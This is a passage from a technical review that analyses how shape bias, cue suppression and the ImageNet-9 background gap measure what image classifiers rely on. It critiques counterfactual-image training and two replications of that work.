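X's answers match the shape in 24% of the pictures. If we drop the 40 answers that match neither shape nor texture, its score becomes 24 out of 60, or 40%. Y has the same score, although its answers match neither shape nor texture in 80% of the pictures. Z gives no more shape answers than X, but it scores twice as high because it gives fewer texture answers. Dropping answers also leaves less data, especially for Y. The standard error of the score is about 6 percentage points for X and 11 for Y.

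A classifier's answer can depend on the shape, texture or background without matching any of them. For example, a classifier might combine a long neck with reddish skin and answer "flamingo" when neither the shape nor the texture is a flamingo's. Match rates therefore miss some reliance. To detect it, the experimenter can keep the latent, the shape and the texture, draw a new background, and count how many answers change. If 20 of X's 100 answers changed, the background would affect at least a fifth of them, even though only ten matched it.

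Random labels also can't show whether a typical ostrich background helps a classifier recognise an ostrich's shape, because two labels almost never match by chance. To test this, the experimenter has to make eight versions of each image, one for every combination of right and wrong shape, texture and background.

### Shape bias and the cue-conflict set

Shape bias is the score in the last column of the table. Among images whose shape and texture belong to different classes,

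shape bias = n_S / (n_S + n_T)

where n_S is the number of answers that match the shape and n_T the number that match the texture. Papers differ in how they combine classes. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet*, for example, is the beginning of the title of *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which reports the median of the biases for each class. If three classes had biases of 10%, 20% and 90%, their median would be 20% and their mean 40%.

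Geirhos and colleagues, whose 2018 work introduced the cat with elephant skin, built the images that most researchers use for this measurement. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as cat, bottle, keyboard and truck. They also collected 48 texture images, three per class, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then combined the photographs and textures using style transfer, which alters a picture until a network's features have the same layout as in the object photograph and occur together as often as in the texture image.

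There were five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class, or 1,280 in total. The two classes agree in 80 of these, so 1,200 remain for measuring shape bias. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all now old, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people, asked to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, still showed a substantial shape bias.

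Geirhos and colleagues note that both people and networks had difficulty recognising many of the images. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the test on a ResNet-50 and got a shape bias of 21.4%, close to the original result. Only 65.8% of the network's answers matched either the shape or the texture. The network therefore gave the shape's class for 14% of all images, the texture's class for 52% and some other class for 34%.

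The choice of permitted labels matters even more. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) averaged the results of many convolutional networks. When they limited the answers to a preselected set of classes, the networks matched the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%. With the full set of labels, the figures were 4% and 21%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 40% with the limited set and 16% with the full set. If a network wrongly ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and the limited set excludes "rabbit", its answer becomes "cat". Kim and colleagues consider this a distortion, but the people in the original experiment could also choose among only 16 classes, so a comparison with people needs the same limit.

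### Texture outside the outline

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, including the white area around the object. In the factorial test's terms, texture and background therefore have the same label in every image. If a classifier answers "elephant" for a cat shape with elephant-skin texture, it may be relying on the texture on the cat or on the same texture in the background.

Wolff and Wolff separated the two by replacing the background and retesting the same ResNet-50. The last three columns below are calculated from their shape biases and the share of answers that matched either cue.

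| Version of the images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The same network reversed its preference. Wolff and Wolff point out that a white background also makes the outline stand out, so the rise in shape bias to 66.3% is not due only to the missing texture. The landscape version is a useful check on this, and its shape bias is still above half. The results for the smallest objects show the weakness of the ratio in real data, because shrinking the objects from 50% to 25% raised the shape bias slightly even though the share of shape answers fell from 50% to 38%.

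Two other groups found the same effect. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background to white, and the shape bias of every model they tested rose steadily. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on images with the background texture removed and found consistent, substantial increases in shape bias.

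### Why the type of image can change the ranking

An experimenter can also create a conflict between shape and texture by filling a silhouette with a patch of texture, which is close to what a CGN does. A silhouette, like a CGN's mask, lacks the object's inner contours, whereas style transfer keeps many of them but distorts them.

Two invented classifiers, V and W, show how changing the test images can reverse a ranking by shape bias. On 100 style-transfer images, V gives 30 shape answers and 30 texture answers, for a shape bias of 50%, while W gives 20 and 40, for 33%. V identifies shapes mostly by their inner contours, which filled silhouettes lack, so on silhouettes it drops to 10 shape answers and 40 texture answers, or 20%. W stays at 33% and now ranks higher, because it identifies shapes mostly by their outlines.

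Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the two kinds of image test different things. They compared how well networks recognised each class's shape in style-transfer images, edge drawings and silhouettes. The style-transfer results agreed mainly with those for edge drawings. A classifier that is good at recognising silhouettes may therefore have little advantage on the style-transfer test.

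In their 2018 work, Geirhos and colleagues also filled their 160 silhouettes with rotated textures and found a weaker texture bias in the networks than with style transfer. A ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in the style of random paintings still chose shape more often than the ordinary ResNet-50. They considered the results from the filled silhouettes much harder to interpret, because these images have no clear division between shape and texture.

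Classifiers showed a texture bias on filled silhouettes but not on Wolff and Wolff's own white-background images. Wolff and Wolff suggest this is because the silhouettes lack inner contours. This is plausible, but the two sets of images also differ in how much style transfer has distorted the texture.

Kim and colleagues did find that the ranking of models changed with a different kind of test. They made separate images of pure shapes and pure textures and tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Adversarially trained versions had the strongest preference for shape on the cue-conflict set but the strongest preference for texture on the new images. Scores from CGN images, which add a third class in the background, therefore shouldn't be ranked together with scores from the cue-conflict set.

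### Does a forced choice measure reliance?

The case for texture bias in the 2018 work runs roughly as follows.

1. The networks recognise the object photographs and the texture images correctly when they see them separately, so they can use both cues.
2. Style transfer keeps the statistics of natural images, so the result does not merely reflect the networks' trouble with unfamiliar pictures such as silhouettes.
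3. When two usable cues point to different classes, a classifier's answer reveals which one it relies on more.
4. The networks mostly choose the texture's class, and people mostly choose the shape's.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, recognise objects mainly by local texture. They support this with BagNets, networks that can use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show almost nothing of an object's overall shape, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right class for 70% of ImageNet photographs. But a small patch can contain part of an edge or a corner as well as texture, so we can't tell from this result which of them the network used.

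In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue from different premises that a classifier's preference for a feature does not show that it relies on that feature.

1. A classifier relies on a cue to the extent that it loses accuracy without it.
2. In a conflict, the more conspicuous cue can win even if the classifier could have managed without it.
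3. Texture is the more conspicuous cue in these images, since it fills the background and brings colour and pieces of contour with it.
4. When an experimenter suppresses one cue at a time, a standard network loses far more accuracy from damage to local shape than from damage to texture.

They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. They also object that the icons in the human experiment showed silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape.

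Burgert and colleagues built their own test from 50 photographs for each of 16 classes. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine variation but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names. The figures below are accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

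| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% when small pieces of the image were out of order. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the second figure.

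These numbers don't show which cue matters more, because the alterations were not equally strong. In a separate check with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by Burgert and colleagues' measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the leftover texture and the artefacts. Most of their photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so they probably contained several clear cues. Losing one cue may impair classification more in harder pictures.

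The deeper disagreement is about what "reliance" means. A classifier might use texture whenever it is clear and shape otherwise, and be accurate with either. Removing the texture wouldn't lower its accuracy, so by Burgert and colleagues' definition it doesn't rely on texture. But if we replaced the texture with that of another class, it would answer with that other class every time, giving it a shape bias of zero. Both measurements are correct, but the first tests whether the classifier needs a cue, and the second tests whether a conflicting cue can mislead it.

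*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), a later work that also suppresses cues, similarly treats the cue-conflict test as a measure of which cue dominates when cues disagree, and reliance in ordinary recognition as a separate question.

Kim and colleagues criticise both sides. In their study, the 88 participants often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the researchers' own images. This undermines the premise that both cues remain usable after style transfer.

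They argue that Burgert and colleagues' suppression test doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The first objection is fair, but the second carries less weight because the networks in the table above classified at least 93% of the original pictures correctly, so dividing by that accuracy barely changes the results.

Their alternative is to rank all the labels by the classifier's output and average the reciprocal of the right label's rank:

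sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the right label for image i. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Kim and colleagues compute this score separately for shape and texture, so a classifier can score well on both. By this score, adversarial training doesn't increase the use of either cue, although it raises shape bias on the cue-conflict set.

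This avoids the problem with the ratio, but it measures what a classifier can do with one cue alone rather than what it relies on when all the cues are present. Background-only pictures have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues also chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, and choosing different classes could change the measured balance between the two cues.

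The original measurement accurately describes how those networks classify those images, and Wolff and Wolff reproduced it closely. The broader claim, that such networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture, now has much weaker support, because removing the texture around the object reverses the preference, and smoothing the texture reduces a standard network's accuracy by only a fifth.

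The same networks seem to be poor at using the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures. Random guessing among the nine classes would get about 1% of pairs right, and a ResNet-50 got 17%. So part of the 2018 conclusion still holds, namely that these networks use global shape less than people do.

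### Backgrounds and the BG-Gap

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to isolate the effect of the background, which neither shape bias nor the suppression test does. It groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Its test set has 450 photographs per class. They cut out the objects with an automatic tool, discarded bad cut-outs by hand, and pasted the rest onto backgrounds from other photographs. They made those backgrounds by covering the original object with tiles copied from the scenery.

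In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from a photograph of the same broad class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class. The BG-Gap is the difference in accuracy:

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the untouched photographs would exaggerate the effect of the background. One of the ImageNet networks classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell by almost 14 points on Mixed-Same, even though the pasted background still belonged to the right class. The BG-Gap counts only the further 6-point drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Five networks trained on ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, and five trained on just the nine broad classes had gaps of 13 to 22. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of the difference between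 the two groups. These figures date from 2020 and describe older networks.

The BG-Gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. If Mixed-Rand draws from all nine classes equally, a ninth of its backgrounds come from the right class. The gap is then 8/9 of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong backgrounds, so a gap of 6 points means a difference of 6.75 points.

A difference in average accuracy can also hide labels that change in opposite directions. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked at individual images, and found that for about 35% of them, a network trained on ImageNet-9 was right about the original photograph but wrong about the same object on a random background. That figure probably overstates reliance on backgrounds, because it compares edited images with unedited ones. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) instead pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand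 image that has the same object in the same place and at the same size, as the definition of reliance requires.

An average over random backgrounds is also a poor guide to the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network choose the background's class.

### More recent models

Newer image models generally use shape better, but how much better depends on the test. In the suppression experiment, CLIP came closest to people on global shape, local shape and texture. A vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet training did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain CLIP's result.

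The wolf-and-elephant test separates models more sharply. Doshi and colleagues compared two transformers of the same size with similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). The one with ordinary supervised training identified both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, while the other, SigLIP, which learned from images with text, did so in 77.8%. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, reached 61.1%. Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score.

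Kim and colleagues found a statistically reliable preference for shape on the cue-conflict set in all three DINOv2 models but only one of three OpenCLIP models (openly available relatives of CLIP). On Kim and colleagues' own images, all six models preferred shape. In a smaller test, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance during training made image models rely less on texture and more on shape. These are all image models with a classification step, so their scores may not apply to chat-style models that answer questions about pictures.

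Bersch, Tran and Roig pasted objects onto backgrounds from similar and dissimilar classes and found that newer models still depend on backgrounds. Because they compared those two kinds of background, their result isn't a BG-Gap.

Shape bias is also a poor guide to how a model handles backgrounds. Across 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between shape bias and an ImageNet-9 measure of how much a model relies on the object instead of the background. Shape bias accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that measure. The score from the wolf-and-elephant test correlated with the same measure at 0.76.

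## Training classifiers on counterfactual images, and the replications

Shape bias, cue suppression and the BG-Gap describe how a trained classifier behaves. Sauer and Geiger built the CGN mainly to change what classifiers rely on, by training them on its composites. Two groups repeated their experiments in 2022 and largely confirmed the results on handwritten digits, but they disagreed with each other about ImageNet.

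### Why random labels should teach one cue

In photographs, shape, texture and background usually indicate the same class, so a classifier can do well by learning any of them. In CGN images whose shape, texture and background labels are independent, the texture and background give no information about the shape's class. A classifier trained to predict that class has to learn shape, because using only texture would do no better than guessing. The same images can teach a classifier to rely on texture if it is trained to predict the texture's class instead. Sauer and Geiger compare this method to domain randomisation in robotics, where a simulator varies everything that doesn't matter for the task.

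The argument is weaker if the training data also includes photographs, in which all the cues agree. If half of the images are photographs, the texture matches the label in about half of the training data, so texture still helps a classifier that can't reliably recognise some shapes. The classifier could also learn to use shape for composites and texture for photographs, since the two kinds of image look different. Training wouldn't penalise this, so the classifier also needs testing on images that don't come from the CGN.

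### Coloured digits

Sauer and Geiger began with three versions of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour during training. Double-coloured MNIST also gives each digit its own background colour, and Wildlife MNIST uses striped and veined textures instead of colours. In the test images, the colours and textures are random, so only the shape indicates the digit.

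They compared the CGN with two existing methods. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses several training sets that differ in how often the misleading cue matches the label, and trains the network to rely on cues whose relation to the label stays the same across them. Learning not to learn (LNTL) requires the experimenter to name the misleading cue, then trains the network's features to carry no information about it. A further comparison added ordinary GAN images, which had no new combinations of shape and colour. The table gives accuracy on the test images, where guessing would get 10%.

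| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original digits and GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| LNTL | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Original digits and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The GAN images barely helped, so the CGN's advantage comes from the new combinations and not from having more pictures.

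The comparison with IRM is not quite fair, because the experimenter decided in advance that the CGN classifier should learn shape, while IRM had to find the right cue. Sauer and Geiger address this in an appendix, where they use CGN images of double-coloured digits to train one classifier for shape, one for digit colour and one for background colour. They tested all three in environments where the colours matched the label 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy was about 85% in each, while the background classifier's rose from 82.5% to 90.2% and the digit-colour classifier's from 58.7% to 65.1%. Choosing the classifier with the most stable accuracy therefore identifies shape as the right cue, whereas choosing the most accurate one in the last environment would have picked background colour. But this check, like IRM, needs several environments.

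Both replications confirmed the main result with the CGNs that Sauer and Geiger had released. On coloured and double-coloured digits, Bagad and colleagues got 95.9% and 85.5%, and Ankit and colleagues got 97.0% and 92.3%. The Wildlife results varied more. Bagad and colleagues reached 81.4% with CGN images alone but only 62.8% after adding the original digits. Ankit and colleagues got 85.1% without the original digits and 88.4% with them, although another table in their paper gives 71.9% for the released CGN. Bagad and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so some of this spread may be due to chance.

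Training a new CGN was less reliable than using a released one. When Ankit and colleagues trained one with the supplied settings, classifier accuracy on coloured digits fell to 69.0% with the original digits in the training set and 43.9% without them. Adding a loss that compares the structure of images raised their accuracy on Wildlife digits from 61.9% to 77.6% but lowered it on coloured digits from 61.1% to 44.8%. Bagad and colleagues found that some digit masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border and never recovered. They added a penalty for mask pixels within three pixels of the image's edge, which made training more consistent and gave an average accuracy of 89.8% on coloured digits. The digit results therefore support the idea behind the method only when the CGN has learned usable masks.

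### One network with three heads

For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger used a ResNet-50 with three final layers, or heads, one each for shape, texture and background. The heads shared all the earlier layers, which started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Each training batch had 256 photographs and 256 CGN images. A smaller share of CGN images gave worse results, and a larger share lengthened training without benefit.

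Each head learns to predict its own label on a CGN image. For an ostrich shape with strawberry texture in a diving scene, the shape head should output "ostrich" and the texture head "strawberry". A photograph has only one label, so training adjusts the average of the three heads to match it. The background head therefore doesn't have to use the photograph's background, as long as the average is right.

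The final answer also comes from averaging, in this case the logarithms of the heads' probabilities, which ranks the classes in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the shape head gives "ostrich" 0.6 and "strawberry" 0.1, the texture head gives them 0.1 and 0.8, and the background head gives them equal probabilities. The products are then proportional to 0.06 and 0.08, so the answer is "strawberry". Even if each head used only its own cue, the combined classifier would still depend on all three.

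The next table shows shape bias on the cue-conflict images and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable. The repainted images are the ones Geirhos and colleagues made from random paintings.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.39% | 76.13% | 92.86% |
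| Trained on repainted images | 81.37% | 60.18% | 82.62% |
| Trained on both | 34.65% | 74.59% | 90.03% |
| CGN, shape head | 54.82% | – | – |
| CGN, texture head | 16.67% | – | – |
| CGN, background head | 22.89% | – | – |
| CGN, all heads averaged | – | 73.98% | 91.71% |

The shape head classified images made with a different method by shape more often than by texture. This is good evidence that it didn't learn a rule that works only for CGN composites. The background head's score is close to the ordinary classifier's. This makes sense because the texture in cue-conflict images also fills the background, so a head that relied on the background would predict the texture's class.

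Sauer and Geiger conclude that they can influence each head's bias without significantly reducing the ensemble's accuracy, which fell by 2.15 points. But the shape bias of 54.82% is for the shape head, while the accuracy of 73.98% is for the average of the heads, and they report neither the shape head's accuracy nor the average's shape bias. Someone who wanted a classifier with a shape bias of 55% would have to use the shape head alone, which may be much less accurate. For the classifier trained on both ImageNet and repainted images, the shape bias and accuracy are for the same output.

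### Where the smaller BG-Gap comes from

Sauer and Geiger also tested their classifier on ImageNet-9, where the BG-Gap is accuracy with matching backgrounds minus accuracy with random ones.

| Training | Original photographs | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Repainted images | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and repainted images | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
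| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

CGN training cut the gap by more than half. The change in a difference is the sum of two parts:

(86.2 − 83.4) + (80.1 − 78.9) = 2.8 + 1.2 = 4.0

Of the 4 points, 2.8 (70%) came from doing worse on matching backgrounds and 1.2 from doing better on random ones.

The loss of 2.8 points may not be a fault. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) predicts such a loss in any model that relies less on backgrounds, because a matching background is useful evidence. Its most successful method, which also trains on altered images, showed the same pattern. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) instead predicts that accuracy will rise on both kinds of background,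 which could happen if the classifier became better at recognising the object itself.

The result fits the first prediction, but a general loss of accuracy may also have contributed. The CGN classifier did 1.4 points worse on the original photographs. If it lost the same amount on every test set for reasons unrelated to backgrounds, the remaining changes would be a loss of 1.4 points on matching backgrounds and a gain of 2.6 on random ones. But the original photographs also have helpful backgrounds, so relying less on them could also explain the 1.4-point drop. Testing the objects on plain black backgrounds, which ImageNet-9 provides, would help distinguish the two explanations.

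Either way, the smaller gap is reasonable evidence of less reliance on backgrounds. A uniform loss of accuracy wouldn't change the gap, and a proportional loss of the size seen on matching backgrounds would have reduced it only from 7.3 to about 7.1 points. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Errors on random backgrounds fell from 21.1% to 19.9% of the 4,050 test pictures, which is about 49 fewer errors, or one in 18. If one classifier was right and the other wrong on a tenth of the pictures, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points, so the selection of pictures probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But results can also vary between training runs, and Sauer and Geiger give only one figure for each classifier.

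The gap can also be misleading when accuracy is low. Training on objects with random backgrounds almost eliminated it. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues, who had found that only this method, of those they tried, cut the gap far below that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. But the classifier trained this way recognised only 71.3% of objects on random backgrounds, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary one. Sauer and Geiger suggest that its smaller training set may be the cause, and argue that a CGN avoids this problem because it can generate as many images as necessary.

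The ImageNet experiments also lack a control that the digit experiments had. No classifier in the tables received the same extra training with ordinary BigGAN images in place of the counterfactual ones. Ordinary images keep the usual link between object and scene, so I expect they would reduce the gap less, but without the control we can't tell how much of the 4 points is due to the new combinations. It would also be useful to test the classifier without its background head, because the ImageNet-9 figures appear to come from the averaged answer, and a third of that average comes from a head that learned to identify the background.

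### A replication with about 35 photographs per class

Bagad and colleagues lacked the resources to train on all of ImageNet, so they used ImageNet-mini, which has the same 1,000 classes but only about 35,000 training photographs, or 35 per class. They took the counterfactual images from the released CGN. The whole study used 112 hours of GPU time, and they describe its results as indicative rather than conclusive.

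Shape bias was highest for the shape head (49.1%), followed by the background head (25.7%) and the texture head (20.5%), the same order as in the original paper. The BG-Gap was 4.9 points, between the original paper's 7.3 for ordinary training and 3.3 for CGN training. Bagad and colleagues conclude that the trend supports the claim of better robustness.

The replication's classifier was right on 73.2% of pictures with matching backgrounds and 68.3% of pictures with random ones, which is 13.0 and 10.6 points below the ordinary ImageNet classifier. The gap between the two accuracies shrank only because accuracy fell more on matching backgrounds, so the smaller gap doesn't support the claim that the classifier relies less on backgrounds. The small training set may explain much of both losses, but the tables include no ordinary classifier trained on the same subset, because all the comparison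 rows come from the original paper, which used the full dataset. We therefore can't tell whether the CGN images helped, hurt or made no difference.

Bagad and colleagues added a test on three collections of unusual images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized-ImageNet contains repainted photographs.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CGN ensemble |
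|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-mini | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 11.8% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 19.2% | 17.2% |

The ensemble did worse on all of them, which surprised the experimenters. It started from weights trained on the full ImageNet and lost almost 19 points on ordinary photographs during the extra training, so a general loss of accuracy partly explains the result. Relative to its accuracy on ImageNet-mini, the ensemble did better than the ordinary network on repainted photographs (30% against 25%) but worse on drawings (21% against 32%). Greater reliance on shape should help with both, since drawings keep an object's contours and remove most of its texture. The ensemble may have done worse on drawings because it learns only an object's silhouette from the CGN masks, while recognizing a drawing also depends on the lines inside the silhouette.

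The replication also tested the CGN itself without the texture loss. Unlike in the original paper, the masks did not collapse, but the texture images still contained scenery, so the loss does seem necessary for separating object from background.

### What the heat maps add

Accuracy doesn't show which part of a picture a classifier used, so Bagad and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of a network's output to mark the regions that contributed most to an answer. On all three digit datasets, the marked regions overlapped more with the digit after training on counterfactual images than after ordinary training, which is consistent with the gains in accuracy.

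On ImageNet-mini, they inspected examples by eye. The background head tended to focus on the background, as intended. But on counterfactual images, wrong predictions from the other two heads usually outweighed the shape head's correct one, and texture often decided the result. The heads could also disagree on ordinary photographs. For one labeled "submarine", the shape head predicted "submarine", the texture head "abacus" and the background head "Arabian camel". The average was "lumbermill", which was not the top prediction of any head.

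Multiplying the heads' probabilities can select a class that none of them ranks first. Suppose each of the three heads assigns 0.5 to its own top class and 0.001 to the other two heads' top classes. Each of those classes then has a product of 0.0000005. A class that all three heads rate at 0.05 has a product of 0.000125, 250 times as large. This suggests that the averaged classifier is poorly suited to pictures whose cues conflict, even when the separate heads work.

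Heat maps are less useful for telling whether a classifier relies on shape or texture, because both are in the same part of the image. A map that highlights the submarine can't show whether the head used the submarine's outline or its metal surface.

### A replication that found no gain

Ankit and colleagues used the same small dataset, the released CGN and a trained ResNet-50 with three heads, but got very different results. The ordinary classifier had a shape bias of 48.1%, compared with 47.0% for both the shape and background heads and 37.0% for the texture head. The ordinary classifier and the CGN ensemble had similar accuracy on the training images (91.3% and 90.3%), but on new photographs the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 73.12% and the ensemble's was 11.36%.

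They also report a slightly larger BG-Gap after CGN training.

| Training | Original photographs | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Printed BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.27% | 6.37% | 7.65% | 1.28 |
| With CGN images | 18.2% | 14.05% | 12.35% | 1.7 |

The first gap should be −1.28, because accuracy was higher on random backgrounds. More importantly, guessing among nine classes would be right 11.1% of the time, and these classifiers' accuracy on the edited pictures was near or below that level. Ankit and colleagues consider the percentages too low to support any conclusion.

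They attribute the low accuracy to the small training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary classifier picked the correct class out of 1,000 for 73% of new photographs. Choosing among nine broad classes should have been much easier, and ImageNet classifiers in the original paper and in the work of Xiao and colleagues classified about 96% of the original ImageNet-9 photographs correctly. A mistake in matching the 1,000 labels to the nine broad classes seems more likely.

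Ankit and colleagues attribute the ensemble's 11.36% to the unrealistic counterfactual images. They support this with a heat map of one photograph of an iPod. The ordinary ResNet-50 used both the object and its surroundings and labelled the photograph correctly, while the ensemble didn't use the surroundings and labelled it "American chameleon". But Bagad and colleagues got 56% with images from the same CGN, so the realism of the images can't explain the difference between the two replications.

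### Different baselines for shape bias

How each group calculated shape bias may also matter. The usual formula divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. Bagad and colleagues define shape bias as the share of all test images for which the classifier gives the shape's class. For the ResNet-50 that Wolff and Wolff tested, the usual formula gives 21.4%, while this definition would give 14%.

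The paper doesn't make clear whether Bagad and colleagues followed their own definition. If they did, their shape head identified the correct shape in 49.1% of all cue-conflict images, three and a half times as often as the ordinary ResNet-50, despite being much less accurate on photographs. Their figures are easier to explain if they used the usual formula.

Ankit and colleagues give no formula for the score. Their baseline of 48.1% is more than twice the 21% to 22% that three other groups found for a ResNet-50. Bagad and colleagues' definition can't explain the difference, because it lowers the score.

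A mistake in matching labels could explain scores near 50%. If a program compares a classifier's answers with the wrong classes, the answers will match the shape about as often as the texture by chance, and the usual formula will give about 50%. Three of the four scores are close to that, but the texture head's 37% fits less well. With 1,200 images and 16 classes, chance would produce about 75 matches of each kind and a standard error of about 4 points, so 37% is around three standard errors below 50%, perhaps because only some of the labels were wrong.

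This explanation is a guess, though it would explain both the strange baseline and the near-chance accuracies. In any case, the baseline is so far from the established value that comparing 48.1% with 47.0% is poor evidence against the original claim. The first replication is more credible on shape bias, because the differences between its heads don't depend on a missing baseline. Neither replication confirms that CGN training makes an ImageNet classifier more accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds, so that claim still depends on the 1.2 points in the original experiment.

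### A smaller CGN and altered masks

The computation needed to run a CGN limits how many images it can supply for training. *SKDCGN*, whose authors include three of the four members of the second replication team, tries to reduce that computation by training a separate small generator to imitate each of the three networks. The small generators have 19.2 million parameters in total, compared with 267.6 million in the original CGN. The original's total includes the fourth BigGAN, which is needed only for training. Without it, the original has about 212 million parameters, about eleven times as many as the small generators.

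The copies resembled the original outputs fairly well on digits and less well on ImageNet, especially for texture. But they failed on new random latents and couldn't produce images beyond those in the test set. This makes them much less useful, because the main advantage of a CGN over a fixed collection of edited photographs is that it can generate unlimited new images. *SKDCGN* reports no accuracy for an ImageNet classifier trained on the copies' images.

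A separate experiment used full-size CGNs for double-coloured digits and altered the masks before composing the images. A classifier trained on these images scored 15.0% on test images when the masks had random noise added, 13.5% when they were randomly rotated, and 58.9% when their opacity was reduced to 75%. The paper describes this classifier as distinguishing generated images from real ones, but guessing would then give about 50%, so the scores make more sense if the task was to name one of ten digits.

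*SKDCGN* concludes that lower opacity improves the classifier. Lower opacity clearly did better than noise or rotation, but the table has no result for unaltered masks. The two replications got between 85% and 92% on the same kind of digits with the released CGN, so 58.9% may well be worse than unaltered masks would give. The experiment is better evidence that damaged masks ruin the training data, which is consistent with the collapsed masks in the replications.

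### Cues without a network of their own

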